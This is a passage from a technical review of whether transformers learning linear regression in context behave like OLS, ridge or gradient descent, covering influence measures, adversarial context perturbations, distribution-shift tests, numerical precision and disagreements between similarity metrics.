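If OLS has more noiseless examples than it needs to determine the weights, the residual eᵢ is zero and deleting one example usually doesn't change the prediction, even where the label sensitivity is large. For a gradient step with fixed step size η, deleting example i removes ηyᵢ(xᵢ·x_q) from the prediction, regardless of the other examples.

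The effects of separate deletions therefore add up for a gradient step but not for ridge. In the running example, deleting the first pair raises the ridge prediction by 0.2 and deleting the second lowers it by 0.8, but deleting both lowers it by 0.8 rather than by 0.6, the sum of the separate effects. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that linear attention has this additive property. It also describes a gradient-like update for transformer blocks in general, but points out that any sequence of additive updates can take that form. The form alone is therefore not evidence of gradient descent on the regression loss.

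Recent studies of larger models measure the loss instead of the prediction. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) fits simple models that predict a network's loss based on which examples or training tasks are present. For in-context learning, a model that allowed interactions had about half the residual error of an additive one. The network's predictions could still be additive, because squaring or taking a logarithm to compute the loss also creates interactions.

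Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, studied transformers that classify rows of a table from labelled rows in the context. They fit ridge regression to the network's internal representations of the rows and score the influence of example i on a query as

(m_qᵀ(MᵀM + λI)⁻¹mᵢ)(r_q·rᵢ)

where the rows of M are the representations mᵢ of the context examples, m_q represents the query, and r_q and rᵢ are the ridge model's residuals. The first factor is the ridge label sensitivity, with representations in place of inputs. Over 38 datasets, the scores had an average rank correlation with true leave-one-out effects of 0.79 for one network, TabDPT, and 0.67 for another, TabICLv2.

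The 0.67 comes from scoring each example's influence on itself. Scores for influence on other queries, the version closest to a label sensitivity, reached only 0.33 on the same network. The representations also depend on the context labels, so these networks may not be linear in the labels even if ridge regression described their last stage perfectly.

Reordering the examples is a test that takes less computation because it needs no reference predictions. The predictions of OLS, ridge and full-batch gradient descent don't depend on the order of the examples, but those of one-pass stochastic gradient descent do. On regression with one input variable, *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) found that transformers that process the context incrementally had fairly low average sensitivity to order. By contrast, *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023)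 tested LLaMa-7B, a language model, on news classification with eight examples and found that its in-context predictions varied much more with order than its predictions after gradient-descent training on the same examples.

### Searching for the worst change

For an algorithm that is linear in the labels, the worst change to n labels moves the prediction √n times as far as a typical random change of the same total size, or about 6.3 times as far with 40 examples. This ratio may be much larger for a nonlinear learner if its prediction shifts drastically when the labels change in a few directions that random changes rarely follow.

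Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, searched for such directions. They trained one-layer linear-attention networks and standard transformers with 2 to 16 layers on noiseless problems in 20 dimensions, with 40 examples. An attack picks k examples at random and changes their inputs, their labels or both, so that the network predicts a chosen wrong value. The target is

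(1 − α) w·x_q + α w⊥·x_q

where w⊥ is a random vector orthogonal to w, and α between 0 and 1 sets how far the target moves from the true answer. For standard transformers, the search took 100 gradient-descent steps on the squared gap between prediction and target. Anwar and colleagues limit how many examples an attack may change, but state no limit on the size of the changes.

In this setup, the squares of the OLS sensitivities add up to about 1.05 on average, so a typical single sensitivity is 0.16. Moving the OLS prediction by one standard deviation of the labels, about 4.5, then requires changing one label by about 28, or each of seven labels by about 4. Single-label attacks are therefore likely to produce labels far outside the training range.

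Anwar and colleagues prove that replacing any single example can force a one-layer linear-attention network to output any value. The running example shows why, since setting y₂ to 15 makes the gradient step predict 3 for the query (0, 1). In their experiments on an eight-layer transformer, changing one input brought the prediction close to the target, but attacks on labels generally had to change several labels.

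That last result may reflect the search more than the transformer. Single-label attacks on OLS also succeeded much less often than single-input attacks, even though changing one label with nonzero sensitivity can move the OLS prediction to any target. The search on OLS used 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. If it minimised each prompt's own squared error, each step closed a fraction 0.02s² of the gap between the prediction and the target, where s is the label's sensitivity. For a sensitivity of 0.16, that is about 0.05% per step, which would leave about 60% of the gap after 1,000 steps.

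### Whether attacks transfer

Anwar and colleagues reasoned that similar algorithms should be vulnerable to the same attacks, and tested three kinds of transfer.

- Between transformers of the same depth but with different random starting weights, attacks on three inputs transferred well at three and six layers and progressively worse in deeper networks. Attacks on seven labels followed a similar pattern.
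- Attacks computed from the gradient-step formula hit their targets on trained linear-attention networks. On standard transformers of every depth tested, they caused large errors but missed the target.
- Between OLS and transformers, the squared gap between the two predictions on attacked prompts grew as α increased. For attacks on inputs, it was much larger when the attack came from the transformer than when it came from OLS.

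The gradient-step result agrees with the evidence from error curves and query gradients, which had already ruled out a single step for deep transformers. The OLS result is less clear because the paper's abstract says attacks do not transfer well between OLS and transformers, but its detailed results show attacks on OLS produced similar predictions in some transformers. The 16-layer network behaved anomalously throughout.

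Anwar and colleagues take the asymmetry as a hint that transformers are less robust than OLS. Two ordinary algorithms can produce a similar asymmetry for the opposite reason. For algorithms linear in the labels, the smallest change that moves algorithm a by a given amount moves algorithm b by a fraction s_a·s_b/‖s_a‖² of that amount. In the running example:

| Smallest label change that adds 2 to the prediction of | New labels | OLS predicts | Ridge predicts | Squared gap |
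|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | (1, 4) | 3 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (0, 7) | 7 | 2.8 | 17.64 |

The gap is larger when the attack comes from ridge because ridge is less sensitive, so shifting its predictions takes larger changes to the context examples. A larger gap on transformer-derived attacks therefore does not by itself show that transformers are easier to mislead. Measuring the size of the changes would help determine whether they are.

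If an attack fails to transfer between two learners, they compute different functions on the attacked prompts. They may still agree on training prompts, where both may be near-optimal. As Anwar and colleagues acknowledge, the failure also leaves open whether the learners use different algorithms or different versions of the same one. The search for attacks also favors those that exploit peculiarities of the network under attack. If two networks each equal OLS plus a different small error, an attack on one may exploit its error and have little effect on the other. Since attacks failed to transfer even between deep transformers trained in the same way, their failure to transfer to OLS is weak evidence against OLS specifically.

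Attacks can give firmer evidence about linearity in the labels. Anwar and colleagues found that training on prompts with three altered examples made transformers considerably more resistant to attacks that altered seven. A network that resists changes of any size to a label cannot be linear in that label, unless it ignores the label. The finite search again limits the conclusion, since a change that 100 gradient steps failed to find could still succeed.

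Later work has mostly studied how to make learners robust rather than which algorithm they resemble. In its review of this work, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) reports that *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) found deeper transformers more robust. Anwar and colleagues, however, saw no consistent benefit from depth in regression. Kumano's own study keeps the context clean and perturbs the query, so it does not measure responses to changed examples.

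A transfer test to identify the algorithm would use networks trained with label noise and keep each change no larger than that noise. It would report how far the learner's and the reference's predictions each move, both for random changes and for the worst ones found. As with SPD, the same comparison between two networks with different starting weights would provide a baseline.

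## How the test distribution affects measured agreement

Every metric so far is an average over prompts, and most studies draw those prompts from the training distribution. A learner that differs from the reference algorithm only on prompts outside that distribution therefore gets a perfect score. This test cannot distinguish a network that carries out a general algorithm from one that has fitted a rule to its training distribution, because both have the same training loss.

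The running example shows how large a difference the test distribution can hide. Suppose a learner computes the OLS prediction and clips it to the range from −10 to 10. With weights (2, 1) and standard Gaussian queries, clipping affects about one query in 130,000, and the SPD from OLS is under 0.00001. If the context labels are multiplied by 3, clipping affects 14% of queries and the SPD rises to 4.7% of the label variance. If they are multiplied by 10, the SPD rises to 46% of the label variance.

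A small SPD on the training distribution limits the SPD elsewhere, but usually too loosely to be useful. If no prompt is more than C times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, the new SPD is at most C times the old. For noiseless problems in 20 dimensions with at least 20 examples, halving the weights gives C = 2²⁰, or about a million. Doubling the weights or confining the inputs to a subspace gives no finite C.

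### What each change tests

The reference algorithms respond differently to changes in the prompt. The table gives their weights for four changes to the running example. The true weights stay at (2, 1) in the last three rows.

| Change to the context | OLS | Ridge, λ = 1 | One gradient step, size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (1.4, 0.8) | (1.0, 0.6) |
| Labels multiplied by 3 | (6, 3) | (4.2, 2.4) | (3.0, 1.8) |
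| Inputs multiplied by 3 | (2, 1) | (1.90, 0.99) | (9.0, 5.4) |
| Second coordinate of each input divided by 10 | (2, 1) | (1.36, 0.07) | (0.82, 0.04) |
| Each pair repeated four times | (2, 1) | (1.79, 0.97) | (4.0, 2.4) |

Rescaling the labels multiplies all three weight vectors by the same factor, so it cannot distinguish these algorithms from one another. It can distinguish them from learners whose predictions are not linear in the labels. Similarly, lengthening the query can distinguish them from learners whose predictions are not linear in the query.

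Changing the scale or covariance of the inputs shows how the algorithms differ. OLS recovers the true weights every time. Ridge with a fixed penalty gets closer to OLS as the inputs grow, but it estimates the second weight as close to zero when the second input coordinate shrinks. The gradient step overshoots badly on large inputs because its step size was suited to the original inputs.

Evaluating the network on weight vectors unlike those in training tests whether it has stored what typical weights look like. OLS uses no such information, and ridge uses only what is built into its penalty.

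Longer contexts also reveal a fixed step size, as the last row shows. But a network can fail on them for reasons unrelated to regression. For example, the transformers in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) learn a separate vector for each position in the sequence, so positions beyond the training length would have no trained vector.

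### Early tests

Garg and colleagues tested several such changes on their 20-dimensional transformer in 2022. Its error hardly grew when they scaled the query by factors from 1/16 to 2, and it grew slowly outside that range. They also rescaled either the weights or all the inputs, with 40 examples in the context. OLS has zero error in every case. The shares below assume that they divided squared errors by 20 here as elsewhere, so that always predicting zero gives an error equal to the square of the scaling factor.

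| Factor | Error, weights rescaled | Share of label variance | Error, inputs rescaled | Share of label variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 1.1% | 0.30 | 270% |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.3% | 0.013 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.06% | 0.0006 | 0.06% |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.04% | 0.043 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.3% | 0.58 | 6% |

Raw errors don't account for the size of the labels. Doubling the weights nearly triples the error, but the error becomes slightly smaller relative to the labels. When the inputs are a third of their normal size, the transformer's error is 0.30, lower than the 0.58 at three times the normal size, but the transformer does worse than a predictor that always outputs zero.

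Other changes to the inputs gave mixed results. On inputs from a random ten-dimensional subspace, the transformer did about as well as on ordinary prompts. When the input variances fell off as 1/i² across 20 directions, it matched OLS up to ten examples and then stopped improving. In another test, the context inputs all had the same sign pattern and the query usually had a different one. The transformer's error at 40 examples was then 0.004, nearly seven times the usual 0.0006, although Garg and colleagues describe it as unaffected by this mismatch.

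The paper's most telling result came from adding noise to the labels. Noise makes the OLS error peak when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions, a peak that an accurate rule for noisy data would avoid. The transformer's error curve had the same peak, although it followed the OLS curve less closely there than at other prompt lengths.

A small SPD between two learners is stronger evidence when both have large errors, as they do here, than when both are accurate. Accurate learners must make similar predictions because both are close to the truth, but the predictions of learners with large errors can be far apart.

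*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* also tested a single linear-attention layer outside its training distribution. After training on inputs between −1 and 1, the study drew inputs from −α to α, or multiplied the true weights by α. The layer's loss matched that of the gradient step throughout, and both rose quickly outside the training range. The paper explains that the step size, tuned for the original range, is too large for larger inputs.

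One can work out how fast the gradient step fails. With ten examples in ten dimensions and the best step size for α = 1, its expected error as a share of the label variance is

1 − (2α² − α⁴)/1.98

This is 0.49 at α = 1, 1 at α = √2 and 5.0 at α = 2. A reference tuned on one distribution can therefore become worse than useless after a modest change in the distribution. Someone who compared a trained network only with OLS would take the same failure as evidence that the network matches no known algorithm.

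Two things weaken the evidence from the single layer. First, the paper compares losses outside the training range, and equal losses do not guarantee equal predictions. Second, the architecture largely determines how the layer behaves there. If the layer's prediction is a sum of terms of the form yᵢ(xᵢᵀMx_query), for any matrix M, then multiplying all inputs by α multiplies the prediction by α³. The true label grows only by a factor of α, so every such layer overshoots in the same way.

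Two-layer and five-layer linear-attention networks tracked GD++ well on the shifted tasks. GD++ transforms the inputs between gradient steps to reduce differences in curvature. However, matching the five-layer network required a separate step size and transformation strength for each layer, ten parameters in all.

The step size or penalty should stay at its original value when the prompts change, because retuning it changes the question to whether some algorithm in the same family fits the network on the new prompts.

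### Numerical precision

A network can also differ from an algorithm by being less precise. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of up to 64 layers on noiseless problems with 20 examples in five dimensions. At first, adding layers reduced the error faster than adding gradient steps would. But the gains soon shrank, and 64 layers did little better than 32. The best squared error was about 10⁻⁸, while gradient descent kept improving until it reached the limit of 32-bit arithmetic, at an error about a million times lower. The group's earlier workshop paper, *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, had reported a plateau at 10⁻⁵.

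Liu and colleagues attribute the limit partly to the difficulty of multiplication. Two-layer transformers learned to copy entries and apply linear maps with squared errors of about 10⁻⁸, but an eight-layer transformer's error got no lower than 10⁻⁶ when multiplying pairs of numbers. They also prove that one layer of single-head softmax attention cannot square its inputs exactly.

They conclude that transformers do not learn standard numerical algorithms, which is right for exact algorithms. But a squared error of 10⁻⁸ means a typical error of 0.0001 on quantities of order one, which is far closer agreement than most claims in this literature require. The ratio of the two errors is a poor measure here because OLS has only rounding error, so even a small error in the transformer produces a huge ratio.

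The second test by Liu and colleagues is more damaging. They trained a 12-layer transformer on problems whose input matrices had singular values between 1 and 5, then made the labels ten times larger. This would multiply the squared error of a method that is linear in the labels by 100. The transformer's squared error rose by a factor of about 10⁸, while gradient descent with a fixed number of steps stayed about as precise as before.

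Liu and colleagues got better results with networks built from polynomial operations, but gave them more help by training them to output gradient-descent steps instead of final answers. Applied repeatedly, these networks reached squared errors of about 10⁻¹³, and one of them lost 10,000 times less accuracy than the transformer on the larger labels.

### Saturated outputs and concentrated attention

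In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026) investigated why transformers fail when the test distribution changes. They trained 12-layer transformers on noiseless polynomials of one variable, with inputs and coefficients uniform between −1 and 1, then tested them with coefficients between −σ and σ. Polynomial regression stays exact under this change, but the transformers failed at moderate values of σ, and the error curves were similar for degrees one to six.

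The models' predictions eventually stop following the target and level off at fixed limits. For straight lines, y = a + bx, the largest training label is 2, so one can compare the measured errors with those of a hypothetical learner that computes the exact answer and then cuts it off at ±2.

| σ | Transformer's squared error | Transformer without final normalisation | Exact answer cut off at ±2 |
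|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.000004 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 5.11 | 3.47 |
| 7 | 10.36 | 12.18 | 9.84 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 35.98 | 25.96 |

The error sizes are therefore consistent with a network that does regression correctly but cannot predict values outside the range of its training labels. Naim and colleagues prove that predictions must have a hard limit whenever the network computes them from a final normalisation layer, because that layer's output is bounded.

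But they also have evidence against this simple account. The third column comes from a network trained without the final normalisation, so its outputs have no such bound, yet it fails at nearly the same point. If the cut-off were the only problem, dividing each prompt's labels by their own scale and then multiplying the prediction by that scale should fix it. Naim and colleagues report that this changed the size of the errors but did not remove the failure.

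They also measured the response to rescaled labels directly. For a factor α they computed

r(α) = (average size of the prediction with labels multiplied by α) / (α × average size of the original prediction)

Any predictor that is linear in the labels has r(α) = 1. For the transformers, with or without final normalisation, the ratio fell well below 1 as α grew. This result rules out OLS, fixed-penalty ridge, gradient descent and Iterative Newton on the rescaled prompts, because all four are linear in the labels. The test needs no reference predictions, but it uses only average sizes, so r(α) = 1 would not show that the predictions were right.

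Attention is the other possible cause. If a query gives weights a₁, …, aₙ to the n positions before it, the effective context size is 1/(a₁² + … + aₙ²), which is n when attention is uniform and 1 when a single position gets all of it. In the earlier single-head softmax example, the query (0, 1) gives weights of 0.27 and 0.73 and an effective size of 1.65. The longer query (0, 3) gives weights of 0.05 and 0.95 and an effective size of 1.10.

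Naim and colleagues saw the same effect in their networks. When they widened the query range to nine times the training range, the average effective size in the first layer fell to about 1.8. A layer that uses fewer than two examples can hardly be averaging over the context as regression requires. But flattening the attention, either after training or throughout it, did not restore accuracy. Replacing softmax with linear attention or other variants did not restore it either, so concentrated attention does not fully explain the failure.

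### Directions missing from training

Test prompts can differ from training prompts in the direction of their inputs as well as in scale. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained transformers in 20 dimensions with all inputs confined to a ten-dimensional subspace, then tested them on inputs from the orthogonal subspace and from the whole space. OLS works equally well in either subspace, but the transformers did well in the training subspace and very badly in the orthogonal one.

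Garg and colleagues' transformer had handled random subspaces easily, but its training inputs covered every direction. Training on a subspace does not constrain how a network handles the other directions, so some failure there was almost certain before any test.

A network that ignored the part of each input outside the training subspace and ran OLS on the rest would have had the same training loss as one that ran OLS on the whole input. Hill and colleagues tested whether the transformer ignores that part by mixing components from inside and outside the subspace in varying proportions. The transformer's errors differed from those of OLS on inputs projected onto the subspace, which counts against the idea that it runs OLS only within the subspace.

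Confining the weight vectors to a subspace, instead of the inputs, gave very similar results, but these are less informative about the network. If every training weight vector lies in a subspace, the Bayes-optimal predictor gives zero probability to weight vectors outside it and fails on them. A perfectly trained network would behave in the same way.

The paper also claims that the transformer fails within the training distribution, because with long contexts its error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of OLS. The transformer's error was also several orders of magnitude higher than that of the paper's ridge baseline, so the gap is evidence about precision, as in the work of Liu and colleagues, and is compatible with ridge regression with a small penalty.

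### Weight vectors outside the training set

Goddard and colleagues asked how much of the space of weight vectors training must cover for a network to generalize to the rest. For training, they drew ten-dimensional unit weight vectors from a spherical cap, which contains all unit vectors within an angle φ of a fixed direction. They then tested the network on vectors at every angle from that direction, with 50 examples in the context.

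Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° were accurate only inside the cap, while those trained on wider caps were about equally accurate everywhere. With label noise of variance 0.25, this threshold was near 135°.

In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere, and a 135° cap covers more than 99%. But the most distant test vectors were at least 55° from anything in the 120° cap, so the network was not just interpolating between close neighbours.

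The result is more puzzling because OLS, ridge and gradient descent share a symmetry: reversing the signs of the labels reverses their predictions. Once the cap reaches 90°, every vector outside it is the opposite of one inside, so a network with this symmetry would succeed everywhere from 90° onwards. Goddard and colleagues' networks needed about 30° more, so they cannot have fully learned the symmetry at 90°.

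Narrow caps also show why a specialised rule can be mistaken for a good algorithm. With short contexts, networks trained on narrow caps had lower error than OLS on vectors from the same cap, because they had learned the range of weights in that cap. With long contexts, the 15° network did worse than OLS. Even the networks that worked everywhere still had a small error after ten examples, when OLS has none.

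### Training on a finite pool of weight vectors

Raventós and colleagues compared the transformer with two Bayes-optimal predictors, the pool average and ridge regression. They drew the vectors in the training pool from a standard Gaussian and tested the transformer on both the pool and new Gaussian vectors. The noise variance was σ² = 0.25.

On pool vectors, the pool average is optimal. It gives vector i a weight proportional to

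exp(−(summed squared error of vector i on the context)/2σ²)

For weight vectors newly drawn from a Gaussian, ridge with λ = σ² is optimal. If the true weights are (0, 3), the two inputs of the running example have labels 0 and 3. With σ² = 1 and the two-vector pool from the previous section, (2, 1) and (2, −1), the pool average gives (2, 0.76). Its first coordinate is 2 because both pool vectors start with 2. Ridge gives (0.6, 1.2), and with more examples it would approach (0, 3).

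By the earlier result on excess loss, the network's SPD from the pool average, measured on pool vectors, equals its training loss minus the minimum. Its SPD from ridge, measured on new vectors, equals its excess loss on those vectors. Together, the two distances show which predictor the network resembles and how much excess loss results.

With pools of up to about 64 vectors, the transformer's loss on pool vectors was close to that of the pool average, but it did poorly on new vectors. On paths between pairs of pool vectors, the transformer's error with a pool of 32 matched the pool average's all along the path, including the middle, where ridge did much better than both. With 1,024 vectors, the transformer's error was between those of the pool average and ridge, and with 32,768 it matched ridge's.

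That change alone could mean that the network had too little training to learn a large pool. To check, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of prompts per weight vector by raising the batch size from 256 to 512 and 1,024. With smaller pools, the extra training moved the transformer away from ridge. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors, it moved the transformer closer to ridge, even though the pool average would have had a lower training loss.

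Training a smaller network four times longer, for two million steps, did not move its threshold, which stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 vectors. Below the threshold, the network's distance from ridge regression fell early in training and then rose again. A researcher who tested such a network near the low point would overstate how closely the final network matches ridge regression.

Another explanation is that the network stores the pool imprecisely and averages over blurred copies of its vectors. Replacing each vector with a small Gaussian cloud, whose width was tuned to work best on new vectors, improved the pool average, but the transformer still did better than it.

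The threshold for enough task diversity depends on the whole training set-up, not just the task pool. It roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, from about 2¹⁴ in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁶ in 32, and weight decay, a penalty on the network's weights, lowered it.

The new vectors in this experiment come from the same Gaussian as the pool, so agreement with ridge shows that the network handles typical unseen vectors, but not that it handles much larger ones or inputs in untrained directions.

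### Stating the range of agreement

A defender of the algorithmic account can reply that no finite network could pass all these tests. A network with a fixed number of layers can approximate an algorithm only over some range, so failure outside that range is unsurprising.

The constructions support this. Bai and colleagues prove that transformers can approximate ridge regression to any desired precision, but higher precision requires a larger network. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* builds only an approximate solution from linear attention, because the exact solution requires division, which sums and products can approximate only over a limited interval.

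Ordinary algorithms have the same limitation when their number of steps is fixed. Four gradient steps of size η multiply the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s by (1 − ηs)⁴. For η = 0.2, this factor is below 0.01 when s is between about 3.4 and 6.6, but it is 16 when s = 15. A network whose error grew in this way on large inputs would be behaving like gradient descent.

A limit on the number of gradient steps explains some failures better than others. It cannot explain why transformers fail when the labels are multiplied by ten, because the result of four gradient steps is linear in the labels, however large they are. That failure must have another cause, such as a bounded output or imprecise multiplication, and anyone who uses the step limit to explain failures should identify that cause.

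The reply also becomes empty if the range is chosen after the results are in. Any two learners agree on the prompts where they agree. To have content, a claim needs a range that someone can describe without looking at the network's predictions, and preferably one wider than the training distribution. It should specify

- the number of examples and dimensions, and the noise level;
- the range of eigenvalues of S, or at least the scale and covariance of the inputs;
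- the lengths of the weight vector and the query, and any directions that training left out;
- the reference's step size or penalty, fixed before the test;
- the largest SPD found within the range, as a share of the label variance there, and whether it is an average or a quantile.

In Garg and colleagues' results, with 40 noiseless examples and standard Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions, the transformer's average SPD from OLS is at most about 0.3% of the label variance when the regression weights are 1/2, 1, 2 or 3 times their training size. It rises to 1.1% when the weights are a third of their training size. If the inputs are scaled instead, the SPD is 5% at half their training size. These results cover only the scales tested, and because each test changes only one scale, they don't show what happens when larger weights are combined with smaller inputs.

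Changes in a network's error on the training distribution poorly predict the width of the range. Garg and colleagues found that larger networks often did much better on skewed inputs or mismatched signs even when their error on the training distribution had barely improved. Researchers therefore need to measure the range for each network, preferably over several training runs.

Hill and colleagues suggest a way to check individual prompts. They took the network's internal states just before its output, one for each position in a prompt, and computed the main directions in which these states varied. The first two directions were almost identical across prompts from the training distribution but differed across unfamiliar prompts, and a measure of this consistency correlated strongly with low loss. Such a check could flag prompts outside the training distribution without access to the right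 answer, but it would not show which algorithm the network approximates on prompts from that distribution.

A more demanding version of the claim would build the limits into the reference algorithm. For the straight-line problems, one could cut off OLS predictions at ±2, a value fixed in advance, and measure the SPD between this bounded OLS and the transformer on rescaled labels. If the SPD stayed small where both had large errors, bounded OLS would have predicted the transformer's mistakes as well as its successes.

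## When the metrics disagree about the same model

A learner can match a reference closely by one metric and poorly by another on the same prompts. The next table compares three predictors from the running example with ridge regression at λ = 1, using standard Gaussian queries. The error gap is the difference between a predictor's squared error and ridge's squared error, which is 0.40.

| Predictor | Weights | Error gap | SPD | Weight cosine | Residual cosine |
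|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | (2, 1) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.998 | undefined |
| One gradient step, size 0.2 | (1.0, 0.6) | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.9998 | 0.998 |
| Mirror learner | (2.6, 1.2) | 0 | 1.60 | 0.996 | −1 |

The error gap and SPD rank the three predictors in opposite orders. The mirror learner matches ridge perfectly by error gap, but its SPD is eight times that of the gradient step. The weight cosine gives the same order as SPD, though its three scores lie within 0.004 of each other. The label-sensitivity cosine with ridge, pooled over queries, ties OLS and the gradient step at 0.913.

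Most of these disagreements arise because the metrics measure different distances and angles. Each predictor has two weights, so it can be plotted as a point in the plane. SPD is the squared distance between two predictors' points. The error gap compares how far the two points lie from the true weights. The residual cosine measures the angle between them as seen from the true weights, and the weight cosine measures the angle as seen from the origin.

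A perfect score therefore means something different for each metric. If the error gap is zero, the learner's weights can lie anywhere on a circle around the true weights. If the residual cosine is 1, they can lie anywhere on a ray from the true weights through the ridge weights, and if the weight cosine is 1, anywhere on a ray from the origin through the ridge weights. Only an SPD of zero guarantees that the learner's weights equal the ridge weights.

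Some pairs of metrics identify a match as well as SPD does. An error gap of zero puts the model on the circle, and a residual cosine of 1 puts it on the ray from the true weights. The circle and ray meet at a single point, so the two scores together imply identical weights. The two cosines are a poor pair because ridge lies almost on the straight line from the origin to the true weights, so their rays nearly overlap. Any predictor partway along that line, such as the gradient step, scores close to 1 on both.

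### Opposite scores for a first layer

Fu and colleagues published results in which the metrics disagree. To find out what each layer of a transformer had computed, they froze the network and trained a new readout for each layer, a linear map from the layer's internal state to a prediction. The table compares two of the layers with one step of gradient descent.

| Network and inputs | Layer | Residual cosine | Weight cosine |
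|---|---|---|---|
| Eight heads, equal variances | 1 | 0.954 | 0.069 |
| Eight heads, equal variances | 3 | 0.870 | 0.771 |
| Eight heads, unequal variances | 1 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| Eight heads, unequal variances | 3 | 0.709 | 0.292 |
| One head, equal variances | 1 | 0.954 | 0.001 |
| One head, equal variances | 3 | 0.915 | 0.522 |

Layer 1 closely matches a gradient step in every setting when measured by residual cosine, but hardly at all when measured by weight cosine. Layer 3 is a worse match than layer 1 by residual cosine but a much better one by weight cosine.

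The residual cosine is high because both predictors are weak, so both residuals are close to −y, as section 2 explained. This happens even if the predictors have nothing else in common. For example, one gradient step of size 0.02 has weights (0.1, 0.06). A learner with weights (−0.06, 0.1) has a weight cosine of 0 with this step, but a residual cosine of 0.999. SPD is also low, at 0.5% of the label variance. It is high only when divided by the mean square of the step's predictions, which gives 200%.

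One can estimate what a predictor that always outputs zero would score in Fu and colleagues' setup. With 20 dimensions, contexts of 1 to 40 examples and a fixed step size c on half the mean squared error, its residual cosine with one gradient step is about

(1 − c) / √((1 − c)² + 2.25c²)

This is 0.99 for c = 0.1 and 0.94 for c = 0.2, so a score of 0.954 is not evidence that the first layer takes a gradient step.

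A weight cosine near zero could come from large weights in the wrong direction or from small, meaningless ones. We can distinguish these cases using the residual cosine, because large outputs unrelated to the labels would lower it. Since it is 0.954, such outputs can have at most about a tenth of the labels' variance, so the first layer's readout predicts values close to zero.

The layout of the prompt may explain why. Inputs and labels occupy separate positions in the sequence, so a network must bring each input together with its label before it can multiply them. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* trained a two-layer attention network on prompts laid out this way. The network's loss matched that of one gradient step, not two, and the first layer appeared to be used for copying neighbouring positions together.

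Fu and colleagues say that the transformer has very high error similarity with Iterative Newton at all layers, but this claim is sound only from layer 3 onwards. At layers 1 and 2, the error similarity with the first iteration they list is 0.920, while the weight cosine is at most 0.001. They describe the network as not having learned yet at layer 2.

### Controls

A score means little without the scores of other predictors in the same comparison. The table gives some controls for the running example, again with ridge at λ = 1 as the reference.

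| Control | SPD | Residual cosine | Weight cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 2.60 | 0.990 | undefined |
| Ridge, λ = 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.997 | 0.9999 |
| Ridge, λ = 2 | 0.122 | 0.998 | above 0.9999 |
| Two gradient steps, size 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.995 | 0.9998 |

The zero predictor's score is the floor of a metric's usable range. Here, the usable range of the residual cosine is 0.990 to 1. The floor depends on the reference, so a study should recompute it for each one. In Fu and colleagues' setup, the zero predictor scores about 0.49 when the reference is OLS but well over 0.9 when it is a small gradient step.

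Running the reference with slightly wrong settings shows how finely a metric can distinguish algorithms. The weight cosine hardly changes when the ridge penalty is halved or doubled, so it could not confirm that a network uses the right penalty, but SPD could. By the triangle inequality, a learner must be closer to the right reference than to the wrong one if its SPD from the right one is less than a quarter of the SPD between the two references. That threshold is 0.017 for λ = 1 against λ = 0.5.

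Comparing a network with several reference algorithms shows whether a high score singles out one of them. For the last layer of Fu and colleagues' main network, the best residual cosine is 0.994 with Iterative Newton, 0.987 with gradient descent, and 0.994 with conjugate gradient, which chooses each search direction so that it does not undo earlier progress. All three methods approach the OLS solution, so a network that has reached OLS will match each of them, and any evidence for Newton has to come from earlier layers. The number of steps affects the score more than the choice of method does here, since cutting gradient descent from 1,250 steps to 50 lowers its score to 0.938, a change seven times as large as the gap between Newton and gradient descent.

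A second training run, with different random starting weights, shows whether the remaining mismatch is accidental. Write the two networks' predictions as the reference plus errors e₁ and e₂. The SPD between the networks is then

E[e₁²] + E[e₂²] − 2E[e₁e₂]

If two networks' errors relative to the reference are unrelated, the networks are further from each other than from the reference. If they are much closer to each other than to the reference, they depart from it in similar ways.

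Suppose that two runs have implied weights (1.48, 0.88) and (1.47, 0.89). Each has an SPD of 0.013 from ridge, which suggests good agreement, but their SPD from each other is only 0.0002. Both runs are close to two gradient steps. If ridge were the right reference and training left some random error, we would expect runs more like (1.5, 0.8) and (1.4, 0.9), which each have an SPD of 0.01 from ridge but 0.02 from each other.

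An untrained network of the same design shows how much of a score comes from the architecture and the measurement method. If the study trains a new readout for each layer, it should do the same for the untrained network, because a readout can extract some information even from random internal states.

### Untrained language models

The best example of an untrained baseline comes from language models rather than regression. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined a claim by Dai and colleagues that putting examples in a language model's prompt has much the same effect as fine-tuning its weights on them by gradient descent.

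The comparison uses the model's internal states. For each attention layer, one records the output with no examples, with examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on the same examples. Subtracting the no-example output from the other two gives two changes, and the score is the cosine between them, averaged over layers. A similar score compares changes in the attention map, the weights each attention head gives to the words of the test question.

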